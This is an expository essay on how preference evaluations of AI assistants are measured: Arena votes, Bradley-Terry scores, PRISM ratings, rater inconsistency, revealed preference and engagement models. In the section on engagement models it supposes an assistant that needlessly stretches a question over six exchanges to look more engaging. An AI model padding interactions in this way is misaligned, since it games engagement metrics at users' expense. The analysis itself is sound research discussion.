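# Immediate Ratings, Behaviour and Considered Judgement as Measures of What People Want from AI Systems

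## What a preference evaluation measures

A preference evaluation tests an AI system against people's preferences instead of an answer key. Developers run such tests on chat assistants built on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. Many of the questions users ask these assistants, such as how to word a letter of condolence or whether a job offer is worth the move, have no answer that can be marked correct. Accuracy is undefined for such questions, as Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, so a score needs another basis.

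The obvious way to find out what people want from an AI system is to ask them. An evaluator can ask at different moments and in different states of knowledge, or can observe behaviour instead. The main candidate measures are approval on first reading, later behaviour, a verdict after the consequences, a verdict with better information, and approval that survives reflection. These measures can disagree about the same response from the same person.

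### From votes to scores

There are two common ways to collect preferences. In a rating task, a person reads one response and gives it a score. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two responses to the same request and picks one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public website of the same name, which uses pairwise comparisons to compare language models. A user types any request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. A user who cannot decide between them can keep chatting until a winner emerges. The user votes for one, declares a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The designers preferred comparisons to scores because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard.

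The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's response to another's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the Arena's rankings, calls it naive to rank systems by their average win rate. One problem is that the average depends on which opponents a system faced, and the Arena pairs models of similar strength more often because those contests are the least certain.

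The Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each system a single positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(people prefer A to B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C two times out of three. If C has a strength of 1, B needs a strength of 2 and A a strength of 6. The model predicts that people will prefer A to C in 6/(6 + 1) of comparisons, about 86%, even if nobody has compared the two. Leaderboards usually use the logarithms of these strengths, so that a given gap between two scores always means the same odds. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry rediscovering it in 1952.

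The prediction about A and C assumes that odds multiply along a chain (3 to 1 times 2 to 1 gives 6 to 1). Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their head-to-head votes, excluding ties, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. They propose that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters decide on those details, whereas a choice between two very different answers depends more on taste. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters mostly to a developer who wants to know by how much a new version beats the old one.

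A single score also averages over different kinds of request. When Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge answers to small samples of Arena requests, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of requests about programming games in Python and on 53% of requests for film recommendations. The overall score therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the site's visitors send.

Developers use the same formula in preference fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on people's ratings or choices between responses. There it models how a fallible human labeller answers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the fitted quantity as a surrogate for the true reward. The same caution applies to evaluation, because the formula turns choices into a scale without showing what people had in mind when they chose.

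### Construct and instrument

Social scientists distinguish the construct, which is what a measurement is meant to capture, from the instrument, which is whatever produces the number. In a preference evaluation, the instrument includes the wording of the question, the screen it appears on, the people recruited and the formula used to calculate the result.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss a case where the measure did not match the construct. Some American health-care providers used statistical models to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The construct was need for care, but the models predicted the cost of care, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, and so had lower past costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, Black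 patients made up only 18% of those selected. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because Black patients' lower costs did not reflect lower need.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose four levels for evaluations of generative AI: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. "What people want from an assistant" is a background concept, and approval on first reading and approval after seeing the consequences are two explicit definitions of it. Two evaluators who use different definitions can agree on every detail of the voting screen and still disagree about which system is better, and no improvement to the screen will resolve that disagreement.

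*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the population to the choices made in designing a benchmark, alongside the construct, the observable behaviour that stands in for it, and the metric. On this view, a score holds for specified people under specified conditions. Chiang and colleagues expected the Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

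### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same result each time it is used, provided nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

Reliability is the easier of the two to test, since the evaluator can ask again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored memories about them. Ten people came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called it "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). Ten people is a very small sample, but chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so a single vote of this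 sort looks like weak evidence of a settled preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some ratings record no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person holds no view and answers to complete the task. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Their example is a rater who gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have found the reply balanced the first time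 and evasive the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that, for many constructed preferences, variation in people's choices is noise that averages out. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a large enough sample will reveal it. They reject this explanation where there was no preference to begin with, and where the variation follows the wording or the order of presentation. That seems right, though telling the cases apart requires judging whether a given exchange offers any plausible basis for a preference, and raters and researchers may disagree about that.

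Even high reliability would not establish validity. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent marks, and so will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive", but they are measuring different constructs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns against inferring validity from consistent ratings.

Checking validity is harder when nobody knows the true answer. Alexander and Kling borrow their tests from economists who use surveys to value goods without a market price, such as clean rivers:

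- Content validity asks whether the question clearly poses what it is meant to pose.
- Construct validity asks whether the answers agree with other measures of the same thing, and whether they move as theory predicts.
- Criterion validity compares the answers with a measure closer to the truth, which in that field usually means real payments.

Their own demonstration tested language models as advisers to a household and shows that two instruments can give contradictory results. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting for a water-quality policy in every trial, even at $3,000 a year. When asked instead for the most that a household with a higher income should pay, it gave typical figures between $575 and $1,650. They stress that passing such tests shows that answers are coherent, but not whether they are correct.

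Applied to human ratings, the second test would require a usefulness rating to rise when the answer becomes more useful and stay the same when only its length or formatting changes. In practice, length and formatting do affect ratings. The third test is harder to apply because the evaluator has to decide which measure of preference is closer to the truth, which is the question in dispute.

### Raters and users

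Evaluators also have to decide whom to ask. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice between experts, members of affected groups and crowdworkers as part of building the instrument. For assistants, the most important distinction is between a paid rater and the user affected by the answer. A paid rater typically reads a reply to somebody else's request, applies the instructions and moves on. The user knows why the question came up and later finds out how the advice turned out, so only the user can judge in hindsight the advice they followed.

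Arena voters fall somewhere between the two. They write their own requests, but may do so only to try out the models. Participants in the memory study were paid, but they were closer to real users because they judged answers to their own past queries. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. Automatic judges given the same memories chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. A language model acting as judge predicted the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Knowing facts about a person was evidently not enough to judge as that person would. This is indirect evidence about paid human raters, who may or may not do better than a model.

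### A common notation

Let J(i, y, t, I, r) be the judgement that person i makes of response y at time t, with information I, after reflection procedure r. The reflection procedure can range from answering at once to a structured interview about one's reasons. In a pairwise comparison, i, t, I and r stay fixed while y varies, and the person tends to pick the response with the higher J. A Bradley-Terry score summarises many such choices, made by many people under whatever t, I and r the evaluation uses.

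Four of the five measures are settings of the same function:

| Measure | Time (t) | Information (I) | Reflection (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | On reading, before checking or acting | The response and what the person already knows | None beyond reading |
| Hindsight judgement | After some of the consequences | As above, plus the consequences the person has seen | No special procedure |
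| Informed judgement | Not fixed | The relevant facts | No special procedure |
| Reflective endorsement | After the examination | Whatever the person has in view | Critical examination of the preference and its fit with the person's other values |

The term "considered judgement" covers the last three. The fifth measure, revealed behaviour, has no row because returning, continuing or paying is an action, not a value of J.

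The notation also makes it easier to see when a comparison changes several things at once. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check both answers in 160 Arena contests and then choose between them. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the students were different people from the original voters and had also checked the facts, so the comparison cannot show what the original voters would have chosen after fact-checking the answers.

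Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant what to do about a quarrel with a close friend, who missed her birthday dinner without explanation. The assistant says she has every right to be hurt and drafts a cold message demanding an apology.

- **Immediate approval** would record whether she likes the reply as she reads it, with the message still unsent.
- **Revealed behaviour** would record what she does next, such as continuing the conversation, coming back the following evening or renewing her subscription.
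- **Hindsight judgement** would record her verdict on the same reply some weeks later, once she has sent the message and seen how her friend took it.
- **Informed judgement** would record what she would think of the reply if she knew that her friend had spent that evening at a hospital with a sick parent.
- **Reflective endorsement** would record whether she still approves after asking herself if she wants an assistant to take her side when she is angry, and how that fits with the kind of friend she hopes to be.

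She could honestly report approval at first and regret about the message later. The two records would conflict even though neither was a mistake. Her behaviour is harder to interpret. She might come back the next evening because the reply helped, or because the quarrel got worse and she has nobody else to ask. A log of visits would look the same in both cases.

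## Immediate approval and what moves it

Most Chatbot Arena votes measure immediate approval. The case for relying on this kind of judgement has four premises:

1. Users are the authority on what they want, so nobody is better placed to judge a response.
2. They judge a concrete response in front of them, which is easier than saying in general what an assistant should be like.
3. Ratings are cheap, so an evaluator can collect enough of them for individual quirks to cancel out.
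4. Where one response is plainly better than another, people can see it straight away.

All four are at least partly true. The weak points are how far a user's authority extends and whether the quirks cancel out.

### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset in which one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey, using sliders to mark how important they found qualities in a language model such as being factual, safe or creative, or reflecting their own values.

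Participants then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider position to a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that one score would not anchor the next. The conversation continued with the model whose answer scored highest. Afterwards, participants rated how well that answer had done on the attributes from the survey and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and commented in their own words.

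Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They did instruct the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly because length was known to influence preferences.

PRISM supports the premise that immediate ratings are cheap to collect. Participants earned £9 an hour, took 70 minutes on average and rated 68,371 responses in total. Their pay comes to a little over 20 pence per rating, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Finding out how that many pieces of advice turned out would cost far more.

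### What the ratings reward

In the survey, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average, and factuality at 89. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, asked whether the same people's ratings of responses followed these priorities. They analysed 29,347 responses from the opening rounds of conversations, rated by 1,396 participants. They compared only responses that the same person rated for the same message, so differences between requests and between generous and harsh raters did not affect the comparison. They also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

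They computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed attributes. For example, the number of cautionary phrases stood in for safety. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, other measured features being equal. Relevance to the request was associated with an increase of 3.7 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.9, and refusals and disclaimers with a decrease of 2.1. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did. All twelve features, the model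 and screen position together left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

These results support the premise that showing people concrete responses reveals preferences that a general question would miss. Length mattered more than anything else on the list, although nobody had asked participants about it. But length is a cue, an observable feature that affects ratings whether or not it tracks quality. When answers are about 50 words long, a longer one may contain more of what the person asked for, so the raters were not necessarily making a mistake. However, participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the facts were right.

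An experiment can separate a cue from quality more cleanly by deliberately varying the cue. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and people preferred the more assertive outputs. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistencies. The models are long out of date, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the finding still matters because it concerns a weakness in the raters, who judged truth partly by tone. Researchers have run separate experiments on another cue, agreement with the user's own opinion.

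### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who say they care about safety reward safe answers more than other people do, and found that the result depends on how the analyst measures safety. They measured each of the seven attributes in three ways. For each method, they estimated how much more weight people gave an attribute in their ratings when they had ranked it higher in the survey. The estimates are in rating points per standard deviation of the attribute, for each standard deviation of relative priority.

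| How the attribute was measured | What the measure contains | Average extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text stand-in | One feature of the response, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Fitted combination | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted perceptions of the attribute among the other half of the participants | 0.33 |
| Model profile | How the other half of the participants perceived the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

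People who prioritised safety gave higher scores to models that other people found safe, but not to answers containing more cautionary phrases. The difference between these two measures, the model profile and the text stand-in, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The fitted combination fell between them and was not clearly different from either. When Chen and colleagues mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing a person's priority on safety with a model's profile for creativity, the association disappeared, so people were not just giving high scores to generally good models.

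The three-way comparison suggests that a reported gap between what people say they want and what they reward can come from a poor measure of what they said, but there are reasons for caution. The model profiles average many people's impressions, which makes them more reliable than a count of phrases, and a model that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others too. Chen and colleagues planned the test of the text stand-ins in advance and found no average effect. They added the three-way comparison later and call it exploratory.

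Participants' written comments predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes did not. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only comments written before the ratings being predicted. Simple text-matching rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, but the true figures are higher because the rules missed roughly four out of five requests. To learn how long answers should be, an evaluator would probably do better to ask people directly than to ask how much they value helpfulness.

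Chen and colleagues then tested how much personal information helps predict which of two answers a given person will prefer. A model without personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. They added stated priorities, demographics, past ratings and past comments, one source at a time, and the largest gain was 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a more flexible model, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points.

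The analysis also found lasting differences between people, above all in how much they reward length. But half the participants had held six or fewer conversations, which is too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same people, likewise found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own ratings.

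### How far the user's authority extends

Users know best whether they liked an answer, but they know less about why. When PRISM participants said they had chosen an answer because it was factual, that reason closely matched their own impression of how factual it was, but was only weakly related to any feature of the text that Chen and colleagues measured. The participants were probably reporting their impressions honestly, but a developer could not learn from these reports what had produced the impressions.

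The assertiveness finding matters because users have no special authority on facts they have not checked. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests when they are short-sighted or lack information. They give the example of people who want human-like assistants despite evidence that these can do harm.

Each user is also an authority only on their own preferences. In the American sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three others. Many people would therefore not have picked the model with the best average.

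### Where there may be no preference to record

Research on surveys and decisions gives reasons to doubt an assumption made so far, that a rating expresses some preference even if a cue has influenced it. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of a non-attitude to Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Some answers changed as if at random, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion to report. Later survey research found that the pattern of answers changes markedly when people can say "I don't know".

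In his 1995 work on constructed preferences, Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of options in their heads. One sign of this is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. In a preference reversal, people choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but give B the higher value on a numerical scale. If the same happens with AI responses, one system could win a pairwise comparison and lose a rating task with the same raters. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because an analyst can turn ratings into rankings but can't turn rankings into ratings. However, the resulting ranking may differ from the one people would have given if asked to choose.

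Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses to rating tasks into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes** contain no information about what the person values, so the analyst should drop them or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** contain some information, but it depends on what the person noticed at the time. The remedy is to ask the question more carefully and to interpret the answer with caution.
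- **Measurement artefacts** come from confusion or inattention. One rater gave 91, and on another occasion 50, to a "reply" that merely repeated the user's message.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect real attitudes, although some may not yet be settled.

To tell these apart, they propose four checks on a rater's consistency. The evaluator can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the options, or compare the rater's answers across items that concern the same value. An answer that changes a lot when the item is repeated suggests a non-attitude, especially if the item is trivial. An answer that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order of the options suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.

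Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same message. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the sample included only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether the content could support a preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes, which is close to being true by definition.

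The rate of inconsistency is less certain. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were. The lower figure seems safer, because the larger set may include different answers to the same message, which a careful rater could reasonably score differently.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

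Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

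PluriHarms did not repeat any items, so the researchers needed another way to score each rater. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings)

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates requests on the same theme more similarly than requests picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much their ratings vary.

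The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by roughly half as much. In the appendix's simulations, which drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11.

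Even with these corrections, the choice of raters clearly affects the result, but filtering raters may not improve it. The ratio penalises a rater who sees real differences between a mild and a severe request on the same theme. The consistent raters were also stricter, so filtering may mainly replace a mixed group with a strict one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better models.

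### Judgements that change between occasions

Better evidence on repeated judgements comes from a different field, kidney allocation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight factors, including years on the waiting list, life expectancy gained and number of dependent children. Participants judged 60 pairs per session over three to five sessions, spread across up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the factors and the position of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

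When shown the same pair repeatedly, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were more consistent when seven of the eight factors favoured the same patient than when the factors conflicted. People who weighed more factors changed their answers more often. People who took longer to decide also changed their answers somewhat more often, which counts against carelessness as the whole explanation.

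This supports the premise that people can recognise plain differences, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such judgements probably reflect stable preferences. But it is of limited use to evaluators, because plain differences are the least likely to need a study, and developers mostly want to compare similar systems.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see which factors that person was using. The steadiest group started with relatively simple rules and relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case an evaluator should prefer the early answers. Or they may have been working out what they really thought mattered, in which case the evaluator should prefer the late ones. An evaluator can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend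 also asking people for their reasons.

### Noise, bias and consistency

Defenders of immediate ratings can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that choices that vary with context can still reveal a weak preference if there are enough of them. The kidney results fit this account, because people who are nearly indifferent should change their minds most often.

The reply is sound, but a repeat rate cannot show that it applies. In the small study of ChatGPT users' own past queries, people repeated their choice in 68% of comparisons. That would happen if everyone had a favourite and picked it 80% of the time, since the chance of making the same choice twice would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It would also happen if people had fixed preferences in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the other 64%. Every vote carries some information in the first case, but nearly two-thirds carry none in the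 second. Asking a third and fourth time would help distinguish the two cases, because choices based on fixed preferences would never change, while the coin tosses would keep varying.

Cues are a more serious problem for the reply, because they push many people in the same direction, while random errors cancel out in a large sample. Suppose two responses are equally good, but extra length triples the odds of being chosen. The longer response will win 75% of the votes, and collecting a million more will only make that estimate more precise. An evaluator can cancel the effect of screen position by shuffling the responses, but shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length. The evaluator has to estimate that effect separately and then decide how much of it to remove, because some extra length is worth having.

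For the same reason, consistency does not prove validity. A rater who always picks the longer response would pass every repeat test. If the most consistent participants in the kidney study were simplifying because they were tired, fatigue partly explains their consistency. Inconsistency does not prove that a rating is bad either, since a person who changes a score may be correcting an earlier mistake.

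Repeated ratings are still worth collecting. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost, and the results would expose raters who answer at random. But they list stability over time as only one of four signs of a genuine preference. Such a preference also survives rewording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person chooses. To check the last of these, an evaluator has to observe what people do as well as collect their ratings.

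## Revealed behaviour: use, return and payment

Economists have long preferred to study what people do over what they say they want. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1938, infers preferences from purchases. A shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money reveals that she prefers apples. If her choices are consistent, so that she never buys pears on another day when apples are just as affordable, an economist can construct a utility function for her without asking what she wants. The function gives every option a numerical score, and of the options she can afford, she buys the one with the highest score.

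Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish two things that the theory tends to merge. Revealed preferences are the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions. Normative preferences represent the person's actual interests, and are close to what philosophers call ideal preferences. Economists usually assume that the two coincide. To read a normative preference off a choice, an observer has to assume that:

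- the person had an alternative and knew about it
- she made a choice, instead of letting something happen
- she understood what each option would bring
- the wish she acted on was more than a passing impulse.

The observer also has to know what the alternatives were. A shop's price list shows what else a customer could have bought, but a log of visits to an AI assistant records only what the user did. It doesn't show whether she could have used a search engine, asked a colleague or tried a rival assistant instead.

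The main argument for relying on behaviour anyway is that users give something up when they act. They spend time using an assistant and money subscribing to it. Giving a high rating requires no such sacrifice, and economists have traditionally dismissed such reports as cheap talk. Behaviour also comes from real users with real problems, and companies record it in the ordinary course of business.

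### Five conditions under which choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make revealed preferences more likely to differ from normative ones, and illustrate most of them with retirement savings.

The clearest evidence that behaviour can misrepresent what people want comes from choices they make by doing nothing. Four American companies switched their retirement savings plans from voluntary sign-up to automatic enrolment with the option to leave. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. Under automatic enrolment, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Employees' views about retirement can't have differed that much between the two arrangements, so many of them were accepting whatever the company had set up. An assistant subscription that renews automatically every month raises the same problem, as does an assistant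 preinstalled on a phone.

Complexity makes people put off a decision, avoid options that are hard to understand, or misjudge them. In one set of savings plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds offered. Limited experience matters because people learn from feedback. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years, and each time they pay a fee, they become a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Their early fees are therefore poor evidence of what they want. Third-party marketing helps explain why investors pay widely different charges for funds that all track the same share index.

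The remaining condition is a choice whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person counts anything in the future at half its value. A week ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, and she plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and the task is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so she doesn't. She has revealed two contradictory preferences, and her choices alone can't show which one should count. Similarly, a student might decide on Sunday to have an assistant explain the material, then ask it on Thursday night to write the essay, and the usage log would record only the second preference.

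Advice from an assistant often meets several of these conditions, because users ask about subjects that are complicated or new to them and the results may take months to appear. Choosing between two summaries of a news article meets fewer of them and is more like choosing between apples and pears.

### A model of users in conflict with themselves

A company could misread its users even if it cared only about their welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how with a model of someone working through a stream of posts or videos. They split the user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a forward-looking part, "system 2", and take system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

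- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 remains interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness, after the way people eat crisps.

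A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v̄* − *W* after subtracting the value of the time. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives

expected engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

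expected utility = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so engagement and utility are both zero.

The company sees engagement and not utility. The following cases put illustrative numbers into the formulas, with *W* = 1 throughout.

| Content | *p* | *q* | *v̄* | Items consumed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
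| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

Making the content more moreish raises engagement from 5 items to 9 and lowers the user's utility from 10 to 6. Making it interesting for longer raises engagement to 10 items and doubles the utility. A company that compared session lengths would count both changes as improvements.

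If the company keeps increasing *p*, engagement climbs until *p* reaches 10/11. The user then consumes 15 items and gets zero utility. Any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when moreishness is the only thing a company can vary, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. They suggest that this could explain why heavy users sometimes abruptly delete their accounts.

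Kleinberg and colleagues' main result holds for any range of content. If the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The last row of the table is an example of the second case, where the user isn't tempted at all but stays because it takes longer to get what she came for. They give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

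Drawn-out content is probably the greater worry for assistants. A feed supplies the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot user usually has to write another message, which gives them a chance to stop. In an extension of the model where users must pick each item, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose stops the previous item from compelling users to continue. But if engagement is measured by the number of exchanges, an assistant that needlessly takes six to settle a question would look twice as engaging as one that takes three.

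In the model, returning is also better evidence than staying, because system 2 decides whether to visit, while system 1 can prolong the visit. A return shows only that the user expects some net benefit, so someone with a utility of 6 comes back just as someone with a utility of 10 does. Return rates are more informative when users value their time differently. At the starting point in the table, anyone whose time is worth less than 3 per item will visit. With the more moreish content, the limit falls to about 1.67, and users whose time is worth between those two values stop coming. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest others, such as users who leave as soon as the site proposes a break, or surveys in which satisfaction falls as sessions get longer.

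All of this depends on the assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone could object that an evening of idle scrolling satisfies a real want, and that the regret the next morning is just a different mood. The model can't be used to rebut that objection, because it assumes the objection is wrong. It does establish that if people have both kinds of preference, researchers can't tell from session length which kind a product is serving.

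### Inferring value from several signals

An evaluator who combines many behavioural signals has to decide how much each should count. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to estimate these weights from data and applied it to Twitter notifications. They represent whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable *V*, and aim to calculate P(*V* = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything she did with it.

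Behavioural data alone can't determine this probability, because they don't show when *V* is 1. The method therefore needs an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value, so P(*V* = 1 | "See less often") = 0. They rejected the favourite button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

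A simplified example shows how the anchor works. Suppose people click "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If the rate is 0.5% among the notifications they reply to, a quarter of the notifications they reply to must be ones they don't value, because 0.5% is a quarter of 2%. A notification that gets a reply would then have a 75% chance of being valued. The same calculation works for any other behaviour, or combination of behaviours, without anyone setting a weight by hand.

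The calculation requires three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the user did. Other behaviours must not depend on it, which is plausible for a button people press last. Once someone has pressed it, the steps that led to the press must give no more information about value.

The designer also has to specify which behaviours lead to which others, and this choice greatly affected the estimates. People were more likely to click "See less often" after they had opened a notification, probably because they had to read the tweet before they could judge it. When Milli and colleagues left this link out, clicking on a notification lowered the estimated probability that the user valued it from 0.5 to 0.316. With the link included, the probability was 0.652 after a click and 0.932 after a reply. In the full model, the probability after a long spell in the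 app was 0.906 if the user had entered through the notification, but only 0.641 if she was already in the app when she clicked on it.

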